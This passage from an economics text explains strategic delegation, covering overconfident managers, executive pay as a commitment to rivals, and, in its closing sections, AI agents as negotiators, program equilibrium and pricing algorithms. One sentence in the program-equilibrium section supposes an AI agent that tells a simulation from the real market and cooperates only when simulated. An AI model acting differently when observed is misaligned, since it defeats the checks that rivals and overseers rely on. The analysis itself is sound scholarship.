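A delegate may also be free to do what he thinks best for the principal but be wrong about what that is. In *Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree*, Kyle and Wang (1997) showed that an overconfident trader can earn more than a rational opponent, and more than he would if he were rational. They compared his overconfidence to a commitment device in a market where two firms compete on quantity.

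A simplified example shows how close the comparison is. Two fund managers receive a report that a share is worth 100 more than its current price, but the true gap after such reports averages 60. Each block of shares that either manager buys raises the price by 1. A rational manager expects a gap of 60, while an overconfident one trusts the report too much and expects, say, 75. Each manager knows what the other believes and, if they disagree, thinks the other is wrong.

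| Gap expected by managers 1 and 2 | Blocks bought | Fund 1's average profit | Fund 2's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 20 and 20 | 400 | 400 |
| 75 and 60 | 30 and 15 | 450 | 225 |
| 72 and 72 | 24 and 24 | 288 | 288 |

These profits match those in the worked example of the quantity market, because expecting 15 more than the true gap affects a manager in the same way as a bonus of 15 for every unit sold. If each fund chooses its manager's beliefs as a best response to the other's choice, both managers expect 72 and both funds earn 288 instead of 400. In Kyle and Wang's fuller model, the funds face this prisoner's dilemma for some parameter values, and both hire overconfident managers.

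An owner can secretly cancel a sales bonus, which weakens it as a commitment. She may find it harder to talk a manager out of his confidence, although she can still overrule or replace him. Florian Englmaier argued that a manager's type can therefore take the place of a strategic contract. In his model, firms hire overoptimistic managers to commit to an approach to research before they compete on quantity.

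In Fershtman and Judd's model, owners must give managers opposite incentives in price and quantity markets, but the same bias may suit both. Englmaier and Reisinger (2014), in *Biased Managers as Strategic Commitment*, found that owners hire aggressive managers whether firms compete on price or quantity. For example, a manager may overestimate the demand for his firm's product. He then produces more in a quantity market, which leads his rival to cut back, and charges more in a price market, which leads his rival to raise its price too.

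In the quantity example, managers who overestimate what customers will pay by 12 per unit have the same effect as α = 0.7. In the price example, managers who overestimate sales at any given price by about seven units have the same effect as α = 1.18. Optimism about demand therefore lowers the owners' profits in the first market and raises them in the second. Overconfidence can also make a delegate less aggressive. For example, someone who wrongly believes he is far ahead in a patent race may try less hard.

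Biased estimates can have a strategic effect even if nobody in the firm has distorted incentives. In *Naive analytics equilibrium* (2020), each firm has an analyst who may misjudge the data, but everyone tries to maximise the firm's profit. The model's predictions differ from those of models of delegation through contracts, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

Palomino and Sadrieh (2003), in *Overconfidence and Delegated Portfolio Management*, objected that the case for hiring overconfident traders assumes rivals can see the overconfidence and managers' incentives match their employers'. If the rival in the example thinks manager 1 is rational, the rival will not cut back, and manager 1's overconfidence only costs his fund money.

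Palomino and Sadrieh also found conditions under which a fund that can see a manager's overconfidence will write a contract that makes him invest exactly as a rational manager would, so his bias has no effect on rivals. He may still be worth hiring because he costs less. Suppose a manager's forecasts are right 60% of the time, he is paid only when they are right, and he wants to expect at least 10 on average. A rational manager needs a bonus of about 16.7. One who thinks he is right 80% of the time will accept 12.5, which costs the fund 7.5 on average instead of 10. But if he also overrates his other job prospects and insists on an expected 15, he costs the fund 11.25 on average.

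Overconfidence is common among senior managers. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Learning and Overconfidence in Elimination Contests*, cite research that classed about 40% of chief executives of S&P 1500 companies as overconfident. But confident people may be better at winning promotion, so this does not show that owners chose them to influence rivals. *Overconfidence and Market Performance* describes an argument, going back at least to Armen Alchian in 1950, that people who act irrationally earn less and either learn to do better or are forced out of the market.

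### Simple rules

A player may also gain from being unable to follow a complicated strategy. *Bounded versus Unbounded Rationality* (Gilboa and Samet, 1989) analyses a repeated game between a player who can use any strategy and one who can use only finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of internal states, and its current state determines its next move. Gilboa and Samet assumed that the machine can always return to any of its states, so an opponent can experiment without hurting their later chances.

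The unrestricted player then has a strategy that is best against every such machine, which is to work out how it behaves and then respond as profitably as possible. The restricted player can exploit this by choosing a machine to which the other player's best response suits her.

In the quantity market, for example, firm 1's owner could put a clerk in charge whose only rule is to produce 30 units every year. Firm 2's manager might flood the market for a few years to force a cut, but the clerk would still produce 30. Eventually the manager gives up and produces 15, and firm 1 then earns 450 a year while firm 2 earns 225. A flexible manager who announced the same policy would be less convincing, because his rival would expect him to give way under enough pressure.

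This works only if the other player gains by accommodating the simple one. Gilboa and Samet showed that in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the unrestricted player can hold any automaton to the least it could guarantee itself. If two people bet on whether their coins match and one follows a fixed pattern, the other will learn the pattern and then win every time. Two simple players can also hurt each other. If both firms in the quantity market always produce 30 units, the price falls to 40, the cost of each unit, and neither makes a profit.

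### Principals who do not look too closely

The principal's own ignorance can also serve as a commitment. Crémer (1995), in *Arm's Length Relationships*, explained why a principal might gain by not monitoring an agent closely. If she knows too much about why he failed, she may be unable to carry out a threat to dismiss him.

Suppose half of all suppliers are good and half are bad, and a customer cannot tell them apart in advance. A good supplier delivers on time 90% of the time if he works hard and 50% if he does not. A bad one delivers on time 30% of the time. The customer expects good suppliers to work hard, and she sees only whether a delivery is late. If it is, the chance that this supplier is good falls from 50% to 12.5%. She would rather try a new one, so her threat to leave is credible, and a good supplier who values the contract works hard.

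If she investigates the delay and discovers that the supplier is good, she will keep him, because a new one has only a 50% chance of being as good. He knows this, so he has less reason to work hard and may deliver on time only 50% of the time. The drawback of not investigating is that even when he works hard, he has a 10% chance of being late through bad luck and losing the contract.

In *Asymmetric Information as a Commitment in Oligopoly*, Barros (1997) studied how private information inside a firm can act as a commitment towards its rivals. For instance, an owner who cannot check her manager's costs has to discourage him from exaggerating them, which she can do by letting him sell less when he reports high costs. She then charges a higher price than she would if she could verify the report. If the firms compete on price, a rival who expects this will also charge more, which helps her.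 But the manager can demand extra pay for what only he knows, and if the firms compete on quantity, the rival would respond to her lower sales by producing more.

### When ignorance costs more than it earns

With any of these delegates, the principal has to weigh what she gains from the rival's response against what she loses through worse decisions. When there is more to know, the loss from a delegate's ignorance may grow while the gain stays the same.

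Suppose demand in the quantity market is uncertain. Good and bad years are equally likely, and the price is 100 + *d* minus total output in a good year and 100 − *d* minus total output in a bad year. Firm 1's manager must order his production before he knows which kind of year it will be. Firm 2's manager sees that order and knows the kind of year before choosing his own output.

Firm 1's manager orders 30 units. Firm 2 produces 15 + *d*/2 in a good year and 15 − *d*/2 in a bad one, so firm 1 earns 30(15 + *d*/2) or 30(15 − *d*/2), an average of 450. If both managers instead learn the state of demand and then choose output at the same time, each firm earns (60 + *d*)²/9 or (60 − *d*)²/9, an average of

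400 + *d*²/9.

Firm 1 therefore gains from its manager's ignorance only if *d*²/9 is less than 50, which means that *d* must be below about 21.

| Size of the swings in demand (*d*) | Manager orders 30 units in advance | Informed manager who maximises profit | Informed manager with a visible bonus of 15 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 450 | 400 | 450 |
| 10 | 450 | 411 | 461 |
| 20 | 450 | 444 | 494 |
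| 25 | 450 | 469 | 519 |
| 30 | 450 | 500 | 550 |

The last column gives firm 1's average profit if its manager knows the state of demand and firm 2's manager, who maximises profit, can see the bonus. Because the bonus makes firm 2 cut back and leaves firm 1's manager free to adjust to demand, the bonus is at least as good as ignorance however much demand varies. Ignorance may still be the better choice if rivals cannot verify the bonus or expect the owner to cancel it, because an order the firm has already placed and cannot withdraw is easier to believe.

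## Whether firms set executive pay to influence rivals

Listed companies in the United States have to publish how they pay their chief executives, so economists can check whether boards choose the incentives that the theory predicts. But pay can change how hard a firm competes even if its board never thought about rivals. For example, a board that wants growth might reward sales and start a price war by accident. To test the theory, economists therefore have to find out why boards chose the pay as well as how it affected competition.

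If boards use pay to influence rivals, firms that compete on quantity should reward executives for sales or for outperforming rivals, and firms that compete on price should avoid both. This prediction applies only to firms large enough to make rivals respond, and only if rivals can see the contract and believe it.

### Early evidence from pay and profits

In 1990, Michael Jensen and Kevin Murphy found that the pay of American chief executives rose by only about $3.25 for every $1,000 their shareholders gained, which seemed too little to motivate them. Aggarwal and Samwick argued in *Executive Compensation, Strategic Competition, and Relative Performance Evaluation* (1996, final version 1999) that owners kept this link weak because strong rewards for a firm's own profit would make its managers compete too fiercely.

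In their model of price competition, each owner rewards her manager for the rival's profit as well as the firm's own, as in Miller and Pazgal's contract. Suppose a firm loses *B* units of sales when it raises its price by 1 and gains *D* units when its rival does. The best contract weights the firm's own profit (2*B* − *D*)/*D* times as heavily as the rival's. In the worked example with prices, *B* is 2 and *D* is 1, so the ratio is 3. If the products were closer substitutes and *D* were 1.6, the ratio would be 1.5. Under quantity competition, the best contract instead penalises the manager when the rival does well.

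Aggarwal and Samwick tested this using concentration ratios from the US Census of Manufactures and data on executive pay at large companies from ExecuComp, a Standard and Poor's database. Concentration ratios measure how much of an industry's output comes from its largest firms. They treated less concentrated industries as more competitive, and found that executives' pay in those industries depended less on their own firm's performance relative to how much it depended on the industry's. They found no sign that executives lost pay when rivals did well. They concluded that owners were using pay to soften price competition.

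These findings have other possible explanations. Pay might rise with an industry's profits because rivals can offer a manager more in good times, and his firm has to match their offers. Concentration is also an imperfect measure of how readily customers switch between products, which is what matters in the model, since an industry with many small firms might sell very different products.

Bloomfield (2018) objected in *Compensation Disclosures and the Weaponization of Executive Pay* that Aggarwal and Samwick's evidence consists of correlations across industries, which could differ in many other ways. Later research also showed that such estimates depend heavily on how researchers define a manager's rivals and measure performance. Vrettos (2013) reported evidence that at least some firms reward managers for outperforming rivals in order to commit to aggressive competition, which fits the quantity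 model that Aggarwal and Samwick had rejected.

Joh's 1999 study of Japan, like Aggarwal and Samwick's, uses product market competition to explain why firms seldom judge managers against their rivals. In 2006, Kedia found that executive pay depended more on performance in industries that competed on price. This fits Fershtman and Judd's model, in which owners put more weight on profit under price competition, but is harder to reconcile with Aggarwal and Samwick's argument that strong incentives make price competition too fierce. Kedia's result is a correlation across industries, but her method of distinguishing price competitors from quantity competitors became important in later work.

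### The 2006 disclosure rule

A better test would change only what rivals can see about a firm. A 2006 rule from the US Securities and Exchange Commission came close to this. Listed companies already had to publish how much they paid their top executives. The new rule also made them explain which performance measures they used and what an executive would receive for meeting a target.

Before the rule, few companies had volunteered these details, and rivals had little reason to trust those that did. Morse, Nanda and Seru found that between 1993 and 2003 companies routinely departed from the pay plans they had announced. After the rule, a board that abandoned its plan had to explain why publicly. The regulator was concerned with the openness of executive pay, not competition between firms, so it probably did not time the rule to suit conditions in particular markets.

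Bloomfield studied 866 companies from 2002 to 2009. He recorded whether any of a chief executive's pay depended on a sales target, since data from before the rule did not reliably show how much weight the target had. He measured each firm's ability to influence rivals by its average market share before the rule. He then divided 48 industries into quantity and price competitors in three ways:

- Kedia's method uses quarterly accounts to estimate how rivals' sales affect the extra profit that a firm earns from extra sales of its own. If higher sales by rivals reduce that extra profit, the method classes the industry as competing on quantity.
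- A second method looks at the share of a firm's assets in property, plant and equipment. Firms with a lot of fixed capacity cannot change their output quickly, so it classes them as quantity competitors.
- A third looks at spending on research and advertising. Firms that spend little on either probably sell similar products, and it classes them as quantity competitors too.

Companies whose financial year ended after 15 December had to comply with the rule for 2006, while others had until 2007. If disclosure was the cause, revenue-based pay should have spread a year earlier in the first group. For firms with above-median market shares, the last two columns of the table give the extra rise in 2006 at those that had to disclose that year. The other columns, calculated from Bloomfield's summary statistics, give the average share of chief executives with revenue-based pay over the whole period.

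| Method of classing industries | Average use, quantity industries | Average use, price industries | Extra rise in 2006, quantity industries | Extra rise in 2006, price industries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kedia's estimates | 24% | 40% | 13 points | 2 points |
| Fixed assets | 26% | 37% | 11 points | 4 points |
| Research and advertising | 25% | 47% | 10 points | 0 points |

The increases fit the theory, and none of those in price industries was statistically different from zero. When the rule began to apply to the remaining large firms in quantity industries in 2007, revenue-based pay rose by about 12 points there too. Also as predicted, firms in quantity industries with larger market shares were more likely to add revenue-based pay. More than 15% of those with above-median shares did so in their first year under the rule, compared with less than 7% of the others.

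The average levels of revenue-based pay do not fit the theory so well. By all three methods, such pay was more common in price industries, where owners should want to restrain sales. Most firms that reward sales must therefore have another reason. Liu, Srivastava and Yin (2023), in *Alignment between Compensation-Contracting and Value-Relevance Roles of Revenues*, offer a likely one, finding that firms use revenue in executive pay when it helps investors to value the shares in ways that earnings do not. Bloomfield avoids this problem by comparing each firm with its own past, so his results concern only the increase in revenue-based pay after the rule.

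### Spending, margins and the response of rivals

Sales targets seem to matter to the executives who have them. Bloomfield found that firms were about ten times as likely to just meet a chief executive's sales target as to just miss it. Firms also spent about 5% more on production, relative to their assets, when they adopted revenue-based pay. This was equally true before and after the rule and in both kinds of industry, as we would expect if the pay affects the manager whether or not rivals know about it. But a board might introduce sales targets because it already plans to expand, and Bloomfield treats these estimates as suggestive.

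Firms responded to rivals' revenue-based pay only when they could see it. Before the rule, a firm's production spending was not clearly related to its rivals' use of such pay. After the rule, firms in industries that compete on quantity spent less when more of their rivals had disclosed it. Bloomfield's estimates imply that a rise of one standard deviation in rivals' use of such pay reduced spending in these industries by only about 1% to 1.5%. He reports a reduction of 2.6%, but that figure appears to be the difference in effect between industries that compete on quantity and those that compete on price.

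*Compensation disclosures and strategic commitment* (Bloomfield, 2021), the published version of the study, also reports that as large firms in quantity industries adopted revenue-based pay, production spending rose and profit margins fell across the market. This resembles the prisoner's dilemma that owners face in the quantity market. Each firm may have gained something from its rivals' restraint, but the owners together probably lost.

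Lee and Turner (2023) showed that when firms differ in cost or product quality, paying managers for sales can help the firms collude, which would raise profits. That explanation may hold in some markets, but it does not fit the fall in margins after 2006. Boards' reasons for choosing this pay still cannot be inferred from the fall, because sales targets would tend to reduce margins whatever the reason for them.

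### Doubts about the disclosure study

Some of the apparent increase may reflect better reporting. A company that already rewarded sales without disclosing it would look like a new adopter in 2006. Ferri, Zheng and Zou (2017) describe a dramatic rise in the disclosure of performance targets after that year, as the rule required. Bloomfield left out the roughly 8% of observations where the company's description was too vague, and reports that this did not affect the results. He also found no similar rise in pay that depended on earnings or cash flow. Better reporting should have revealed more of those targets too, and it is not obvious why it would uncover hidden sales targets mainly at large firms in industries where firms compete on quantity.

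The timing of disclosure is another difficulty. A company discloses its executive pay for a financial year after the year has ended, so rivals learn about the incentives too late to respond in the same year. The pay can work as a commitment only if rivals expect the board to keep the same incentives. That expectation is often reasonable, since boards seldom remove a performance measure once they have introduced it. But the commitment is weaker than in Fershtman and Judd's model, where managers see each other's current contracts.

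The classification of industries as quantity or price competitors is also uncertain. Bloomfield's three methods give the same result for only 21 of the 48 industries. All three class coal and textiles as quantity competitors and pharmaceuticals as price competitors, but their results differ for cars, chemicals, retail and banking. The main findings hold under each method and do not depend on any single industry, so misclassification is more likely to have weakened the pattern than created it.

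Companies also choose when their financial year ends, and those that choose December differ from the rest. If the two groups would have changed executive pay at different times anyway, the comparison would be misleading. It would also be misleading if something else, such as less predictable costs, had made sales a better measure of effort in 2006. Bloomfield argues that such a change would also have altered how much risk executives bore, but he found no change in the proportion of their pay that depended on incentives.

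Any remaining alternative cause would have to affect large firms more than small ones, industries that compete on quantity more than those that compete on price, and sales targets more than other targets, all in the year when each company came under the rule. Such a cause is hard to think of, but Bloomfield infers the boards' motives from this pattern, not from records of their discussions.

### Pay and supermarket prices

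In *Performance Pay Plans, Power and Product Prices*, Bloomfield (2023) used supermarket prices to look more closely at how pay affects competition. The data cover monthly prices from 2007 to 2018 for nearly 300,000 products made by 116 companies. The products fall into about 1,000 categories, narrow enough that toothpaste and toothbrushes are separate.

A chief executive's contract covers the whole company, but the company's market share can vary widely between product categories. Suppose a company has half of the toothbrush market and 5% of the dish soap market. If its chief executive's sales target encourages price cuts that take customers from rivals, the cuts should be larger for toothbrushes. Comparing the two categories in the same month rules out explanations that apply equally to the whole company, such as a new chief executive who prefers low prices.

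At a 50% market share, sales-based pay was associated with prices 5% to 6% lower, but at a 5% share it made no difference. Pay based on the firm's accounting results relative to its rivals' had a stronger association with lower prices, which were down about 11% at a 50% share and 1.5% at a 5% share. Pay based on bottom-line profit was associated with higher prices in most of the tests where the firm had a large share, which makes sense because such a manager's pay reflects the full cost of every extra unit he sells.

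The evidence of cause and effect is stronger for comparisons with rivals than for sales targets. Firms with large market shares cut their prices within months of introducing the comparisons, and they made the deepest cuts in categories where the rivals named in the contract also competed. Prices did not move suddenly when firms introduced sales targets. Bloomfield suggests that managers with sales targets first invest in capacity, which affects prices later. This is plausible, but a slow change is harder to separate from the effects of other events. In both cases, the board may also have changed the pay as part of a wider plan to win customers in its most important markets. That explanation is less likely because Bloomfield found similar effects in categories that contributed little to a company's sales.

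These results show that pay can affect competition, but they give reason to doubt that boards usually choose it for that purpose. About 62% of the observations came from companies with sales-based pay. Yet two of the three methods in Bloomfield's earlier study classify food products and consumer goods as industries where companies compete on price, and the owners of such companies should not want more aggressive managers.

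### Pay for beating rivals

Relative performance evaluation, which rewards a manager for doing better than other firms, can also protect his pay from events he can't control, such as a recession that hurts every firm in the industry. Bloomfield reports that the share of firms comparing their chief executives with a group of named companies rose from about 11% in 2006 to 29% in 2019. He thinks much of the growth came from pressure by pay consultants and the advisers who tell shareholders how to vote. A board that follows their advice may not be thinking about how its rivals will react.

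Such pay gives a manager a reason to hurt rivals even when doing so costs his own firm money, which economists call costly sabotage. In the quantity-market example, if firm 1's manager produces 30 units instead of 20 and firm 2 does not react, firm 1's profit falls by 100 and firm 2's by 200. This hurts firm 1's owner but benefits a manager who is paid for his lead over firm 2.

Bloomfield, Marvão and Spagnolo (2019), in *Relative Performance Evaluation, Sabotage and Collusion*, looked for signs that boards anticipate the problem by studying cartels, in which rival firms secretly agree on prices or output. Such agreements leave managers less free to attack each other, so judging them against each other should be safer. Cartel members were about 60% more likely than other firms to use relative performance evaluation. They were about 130% more likely in more concentrated markets, where sabotage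 would do the most damage, and no more or less likely in less concentrated ones.

Firms that join cartels may be unusual in other ways, so Bloomfield and colleagues also examined what happened after American or European authorities broke cartels up. In the year a cartel ended, 9% of its members dropped relative performance evaluation, compared with 1.8% in other cases. Changes of chief executive did not explain this. Firms did not change their use of comparisons with broad groups such as the S&P 500, which a manager cannot sabotage. Outside cartels, firms that compared their chief executives with rivals spent more on advertising, which suggests that the pay made them more aggressive.

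Cartel break-ups make up only about 0.5% of the observations, and the data cannot include cartels that nobody discovered. Still, the results suggest that boards consider competition when they set pay. However, the boards seem to have been protecting their own shareholders from an expensive fight. An owner who wanted to make rivals back down would instead choose relative performance evaluation, because it makes her manager aggressive.

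Managers can also harm rivals without changing product prices or output. In the supermarket study, pay based on how a firm's share price compared with other companies' had no detectable effect on what customers paid. Bloomfield, Heinle and Timmermans found in *Relative Performance Evaluation and Strategic Peer-Harming Disclosures* that firms with such pay routinely published information that lowered the share prices of the companies in the comparison. Publishing this information is quicker than a price war and probably costs the firm less, but it does not make rivals produce less.

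To estimate how much this matters to the economy, Bongioanni, Pellegrino and Shen (2025) analysed more than 350,000 executive pay contracts in *Crushing the Competition*. They found that the number of US listed companies using relative performance evaluation rose from under 200 in 2006 to over 550 by 2017. But about 90% of performance goals between 2006 and 2021 measured the firm against a fixed target. In 2021, roughly 40% of the companies that used relative performance evaluation compared themselves only with broad share indices, and another 25% gave comparisons with named companies less than a fifth of the weight.

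Bongioanni and colleagues put these contracts into a model of quantity competition among US listed companies. In the model, relative performance evaluation made consumers about 0.1% better off and reduced profits by about 0.1%. Greater emphasis on relative performance roughly doubled the total benefit. The model assumes that managers respond to their contracts as the theory predicts, so it estimates the size of the effect without testing whether it exists. The estimated effects are small because a manager compared with 500 companies gains almost nothing by hurting one of them.

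### Owners with shares in several rivals

In the theory, each owner cares about the profit of one firm, but large investment companies often own shares in several competitors. *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives* (Antón, Ederer and colleagues, 2016) reports that BlackRock and Vanguard were each among the five largest shareholders of almost 70% of the 2,000 largest listed US firms. Twenty years earlier, neither was among the top five in any of them.

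Suppose an investor owns equal stakes in both firms in the price market. She does best if each manager cares equally about the two firms' profits, so that both charge the collusive price of 60. Under the contracts that Aggarwal and Samwick derived for separate owners, the managers would charge only 50. In the quantity market, she would also want less aggressive managers than separate owners would.

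Antón and colleagues found that when the same investors owned more of an industry, executives' pay depended less on their own firm's performance and more on their rivals'. Total pay was also higher, which they attribute to compensation for risk, because a manager whose pay falls whenever the whole industry does badly will ask for higher average pay. Some other factor might both lead investors to buy into several rivals and affect pay, so they also studied changes in company ownership caused by a 2003 trading scandal at mutual funds that held a quarter of all mutual fund assets. They found effects in the same direction.

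This is evidence that owners' interests in competition can affect pay, but it is not strategic delegation. An investor who owns part of a rival gains directly when the rival earns more, so she would want a manager who competes less aggressively even if nobody else could see his contract. It is unclear how much these investors influence pay. BlackRock, Vanguard and Fidelity voted for at least 96% of the pay packages that companies proposed. Critics attribute this to inattention. Antón and colleagues argue instead that the investors approve the packages because weak incentives suit them, and point out that almost half of the large investors' private meetings with companies include discussions of executive pay.

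## What changes when the delegate is an AI system

A board that wants a more aggressive chief executive has to hire one or design a pay plan that makes the current one more aggressive. A firm that delegates to an AI agent, a system that can carry out tasks such as negotiating a contract, can tell it what goals to pursue. This makes it easier to choose a delegate with unusual goals, but it also gives rivals less reason to believe in those goals, because the firm can change them after the rivals have responded.

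### Goals that cost little to set or change

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) applies Schelling's argument to AI systems that bargain for people. Principals can shape an AI agent's preferences more freely than a person's, so the paper describes a "preference selection game" in which people first choose their AI agents' goals and the agents then bargain. In the painting sale, the buyer could write "treat the painting as worth 60" instead of looking for a negotiator who thinks so. The seller could do the same, and Hadfield and Koh warn of a race to the bottom that destroys the gains from trade.

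Firms have less control over these goals than the example suggests. Instructions and training rewards leave gaps, as contracts do. Hadfield and Koh stress that nobody can be sure what a trained model is optimising, and they cite Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), who question whether language models have stable preferences that users can steer. A buyer who writes "60" might therefore get an agent that pays 65 when the seller is persuasive.

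Because an AI agent's goals are easy to change, using one also removes a protection that human delegates provide. In the entry game, buying off a manager who enjoys price wars may cost firm B's owner too much, but an AI agent with the same goal needs no compensation. The owner could delete the instruction to fight once firm A had entered, so A has little reason to fear it.

Copies of an agent may partly make up for this. A firm can use one model in thousands of negotiations, and later opponents can learn what to expect from its behaviour in earlier deals. If the agent gives in to one seller, others may hear of it and hold out too, so the firm has a reputation to protect, like Schelling's insurance company. Even different models can behave alike. In *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026), 25 language models bid in a simulated auction, and for every value they were given, the same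 17 made identical bids. A rival could also practise against a publicly available model before the real talks, but this would help only if the firm's private instructions did not change the model's behaviour much.

### What a rival can verify

To rely on an AI delegate's goals, a rival would need to know which model it faces, what instructions the model has and when people can overrule it. In an ordinary negotiation, the rival sees only offers and messages, so it can't check any of these directly. Hadfield and Koh note that developers generally hide the system prompts they add to a user's instructions. A firm could publish its prompt, but the rival would have to trust that the firm uses that text, has added nothing to it and will not edit it before the deal closes.

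Override rules are harder to check because they concern the firm's staff as well as its software. Inspecting the model would not reveal that a manager is ready to phone the rival with a better offer. A firm that gave up the power to overrule its agent would be more convincing, but could no longer correct the agent's mistakes. If the rival can verify nothing, it will expect the agent to have whatever goals the firm would choose in secret.

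Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, considers how much more advanced systems might solve the problem. Leskelä defines commitment ability as the ability to make others' expectations of one's behaviour match one's real intentions, and describes three approaches:

- **Transparent design.** Systems inspect each other's code or internal workings. This suits compact programs better than current models, which come out of training and may be as hard to read as brains. A system could also change something in its surroundings before opening itself to inspection.
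- **A central arbitrator.** Several systems jointly build a much more powerful one to check their intentions. This would be expensive, and greater power might not be enough. Researchers still cannot explain most of what a worm with 302 neurons does, although they have a map of its connections.
- **Networks of trust.** Suppose A trusts B because they share components, and B trusts C because they have dealt with each other before. A and C can then verify an agreement through B.

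Leskelä doubts that any of these would be affordable, work for many kinds of commitment and also suit whatever type of AI developers build. For firms today, the nearest equivalent to B might be an auditor, or a provider that runs both sides' agents. Either could confirm which model and instructions each side was using, if both sides trusted it and it kept checking. Dube proposes a certificate for a related purpose, to limit how much users could gain by misleading their own agents. It names the exact version of the agent and must be renewed as the agent changes. A certificate meant for rivals would also go out of date, since it wouldn't cover a prompt that the firm edited an hour after it was issued.

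### Programs that read each other

If firms could read each other's programs, each could make a commitment that depends on its rival's commitment. Tennenholtz (2004) worked out the theory in *Program Equilibrium*. In a program equilibrium, each player submits a program that can read the others' code before acting, and no player can gain by submitting a different one.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the quantity market, each firm earns 450 if both produce 15 units and 400 if both produce 20. A firm that alone produces 20 earns 500. Two firms that meet once will both produce 20. Suppose instead that each owner submits this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, produce 15. Otherwise, produce 20." Both firms produce 15 and earn 450. An owner who submits anything else faces a rival that produces 20, so she earns at most 400.

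The firms cooperate even though they play only once, sign no contract and don't care about each other's profit. But if one programmer adds a comment or a blank line, the two texts no longer match and both firms produce 20. It is also an equilibrium for both owners to submit programs that always produce 20, so being able to read code does not guarantee cooperation.

Later work replaced the comparison of texts with simulation. A program might produce 15 straight away with a probability of 5%, and otherwise simulate the rival's program playing against it and copy the result. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other, which starts a chain of simulations. The chain ends after about 20 steps on average, when one simulated program produces 15 straight away and the rest copy it. A rival that always produces 20 earns 500 with a probability of 5% and 400 otherwise. Its average is 405, less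 than the 450 it would earn by producing 15. Adding a blank line to a program makes no difference, because only the program's behaviour matters.

This simple design supports a limited range of outcomes and does not extend well to three or more players. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) generalised it in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* and found that simulation can support many more outcomes, especially if the programs share a source of random numbers. Firms using language models would still have to give each other a runnable copy of the whole agent, including its instructions. The method would also fail if an agent could tell a simulation from the real market and cooperate only in the simulation.

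### Pricing algorithms as commitments

A simple pricing algorithm can act as a commitment even if nobody outside the firm can read it, because rivals see the prices it sets. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Brown and MacKay found that some online retailers change prices much more often than others and respond automatically to rivals' prices. In their model, firms choose pricing rules instead of single prices, which can raise prices without collusion.

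For example, suppose that in the price market from earlier, firm 1 changes its price once a week, while firm 2's software reacts within minutes. Firm 1 knows firm 2's pricing rule and takes it into account when choosing its own price.

| Firm 2's rule | Prices of firms 1 and 2 | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (both set prices at the same time) | 46.67 and 46.67 | 1,422 | 1,422 |
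| Charge the most profitable reply | 48.57 and 47.14 | 1,429 | 1,473 |
| Match firm 1's price | 60 and 60 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Charge 2 less than firm 1 | 59 and 57 | 1,521 | 1,665 |

If firm 2 matches every price, firm 1 cannot win customers by undercutting it, so firm 1 charges the price that two colluding owners would choose. Firm 2 does even better by always charging slightly less than firm 1. Under either rule, firm 2 is tempted to deviate once firm 1 has set its price. If firm 1 charges 60, for example, firm 2 could earn 1,800 by dropping the matching rule and charging 50. Unlike a secret change to a negotiator's instructions, this change would be visible in firm 2's next price, and firm 1 could respond the following week.

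Much of the later research concerns algorithms that learn their own pricing rules. Hadfield and Koh describe experiments in which independent learning algorithms arrived at prices above the competitive level, including work with language models by Fish and colleagues (2024). They also cite evidence from German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing was introduced in 2017. Some researchers attribute the high prices to algorithms that experiment too little to discover that undercutting rivals would be profitable. In that case no owner has chosen a commitment, so high prices alone do not show that firms are delegating strategically.

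### Misleading one's own agent

A user may describe her situation to an agent and let it work out what to do, instead of picking its goal from a menu. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2022) found that users can often gain by misreporting their goals or circumstances to their agents. The agents they studied minimise regret, meaning they adjust until, on average, they do almost as well as the best single action would have done.

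In the quantity market, suppose both owners use learning agents. If firm 1's owner tells her agent that each unit costs 25, instead of the true cost of 40, the agent learns to behave like a manager with a profit weight of 0.625. Once firm 2's agent has adapted, firm 1's true profit is 450 instead of 400. If both owners misreport, each does best to claim a cost of 28, and they face the same prisoner's dilemma as owners who reward sales.

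Firm 2's agent cuts output because it keeps observing a market in which firm 1 produces a lot, so firm 2 never has to see the false report. A principal can therefore get around the problem of secret contracts when the agents meet many times. In a single negotiation, the other side's agent would have no time to learn.

Dube extended this work with a general result about agents that follow a fixed rule. The most a user can gain by misreporting is the difference between her payoff from the best action she could steer the agent to and her payoff from the action it takes when she is honest. Suppose an advertiser values an advertising slot at 200, pays whatever she bids if she wins, and faces one competing bid that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300. Her best bid is 100, but a safety rule makes her agent bid only 40% of the value she reports. If she is honest, it bids 80 and she earns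 32 on average. If she claims a value of 250, it bids 100 and she earns 33.3 on average.

In Dube's test, the 25 models bid for clients in this kind of auction under a somewhat different cap, and all of them earned honest clients less than they could have. Dube imposed the cap for the experiment, so the result does not measure the models' own safety training. Misreporting also helps for a different reason than in Kolumbus and Nisan's work. Dube's advertiser uses it to correct an agent that bids too little, and her competitor's behaviour stays the same, whereas in the quantity market misreporting is profitable only because the rival's agent responds.

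Whether a user should tell her bidding agent her true value also depends on the auction rules. If the agent bids the value she reports, she should be honest when the winner pays the second-highest bid, but understate her value when the winner pays their own bid. Dube notes that Kolumbus and Nisan found the reverse for learning agents, whose users should be honest when winners pay their own bids.

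### Which settings change a bargain

A direct test of strategic delegation would let principals choose their agents' goals, disclose those goals to the other side, and check whether the other side responded. The closest 2026 experiment is Liang and Xu's *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, but the researchers chose the goals themselves. They ran 9,840 negotiations between language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer with private information about whether demand was high or low bargained with a seller over a quantity and a payment for up to ten rounds.

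A deploying firm's choice of model affected the surplus, meaning how much the two sides gained together. The weakest models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and none for the strongest. The choice of provider affected how the surplus was split. When a model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer received on average 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. A strong model could still negotiate poorly in a particular role, as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max did when it sold to the other providers' top models and kept only 27% of the surplus.

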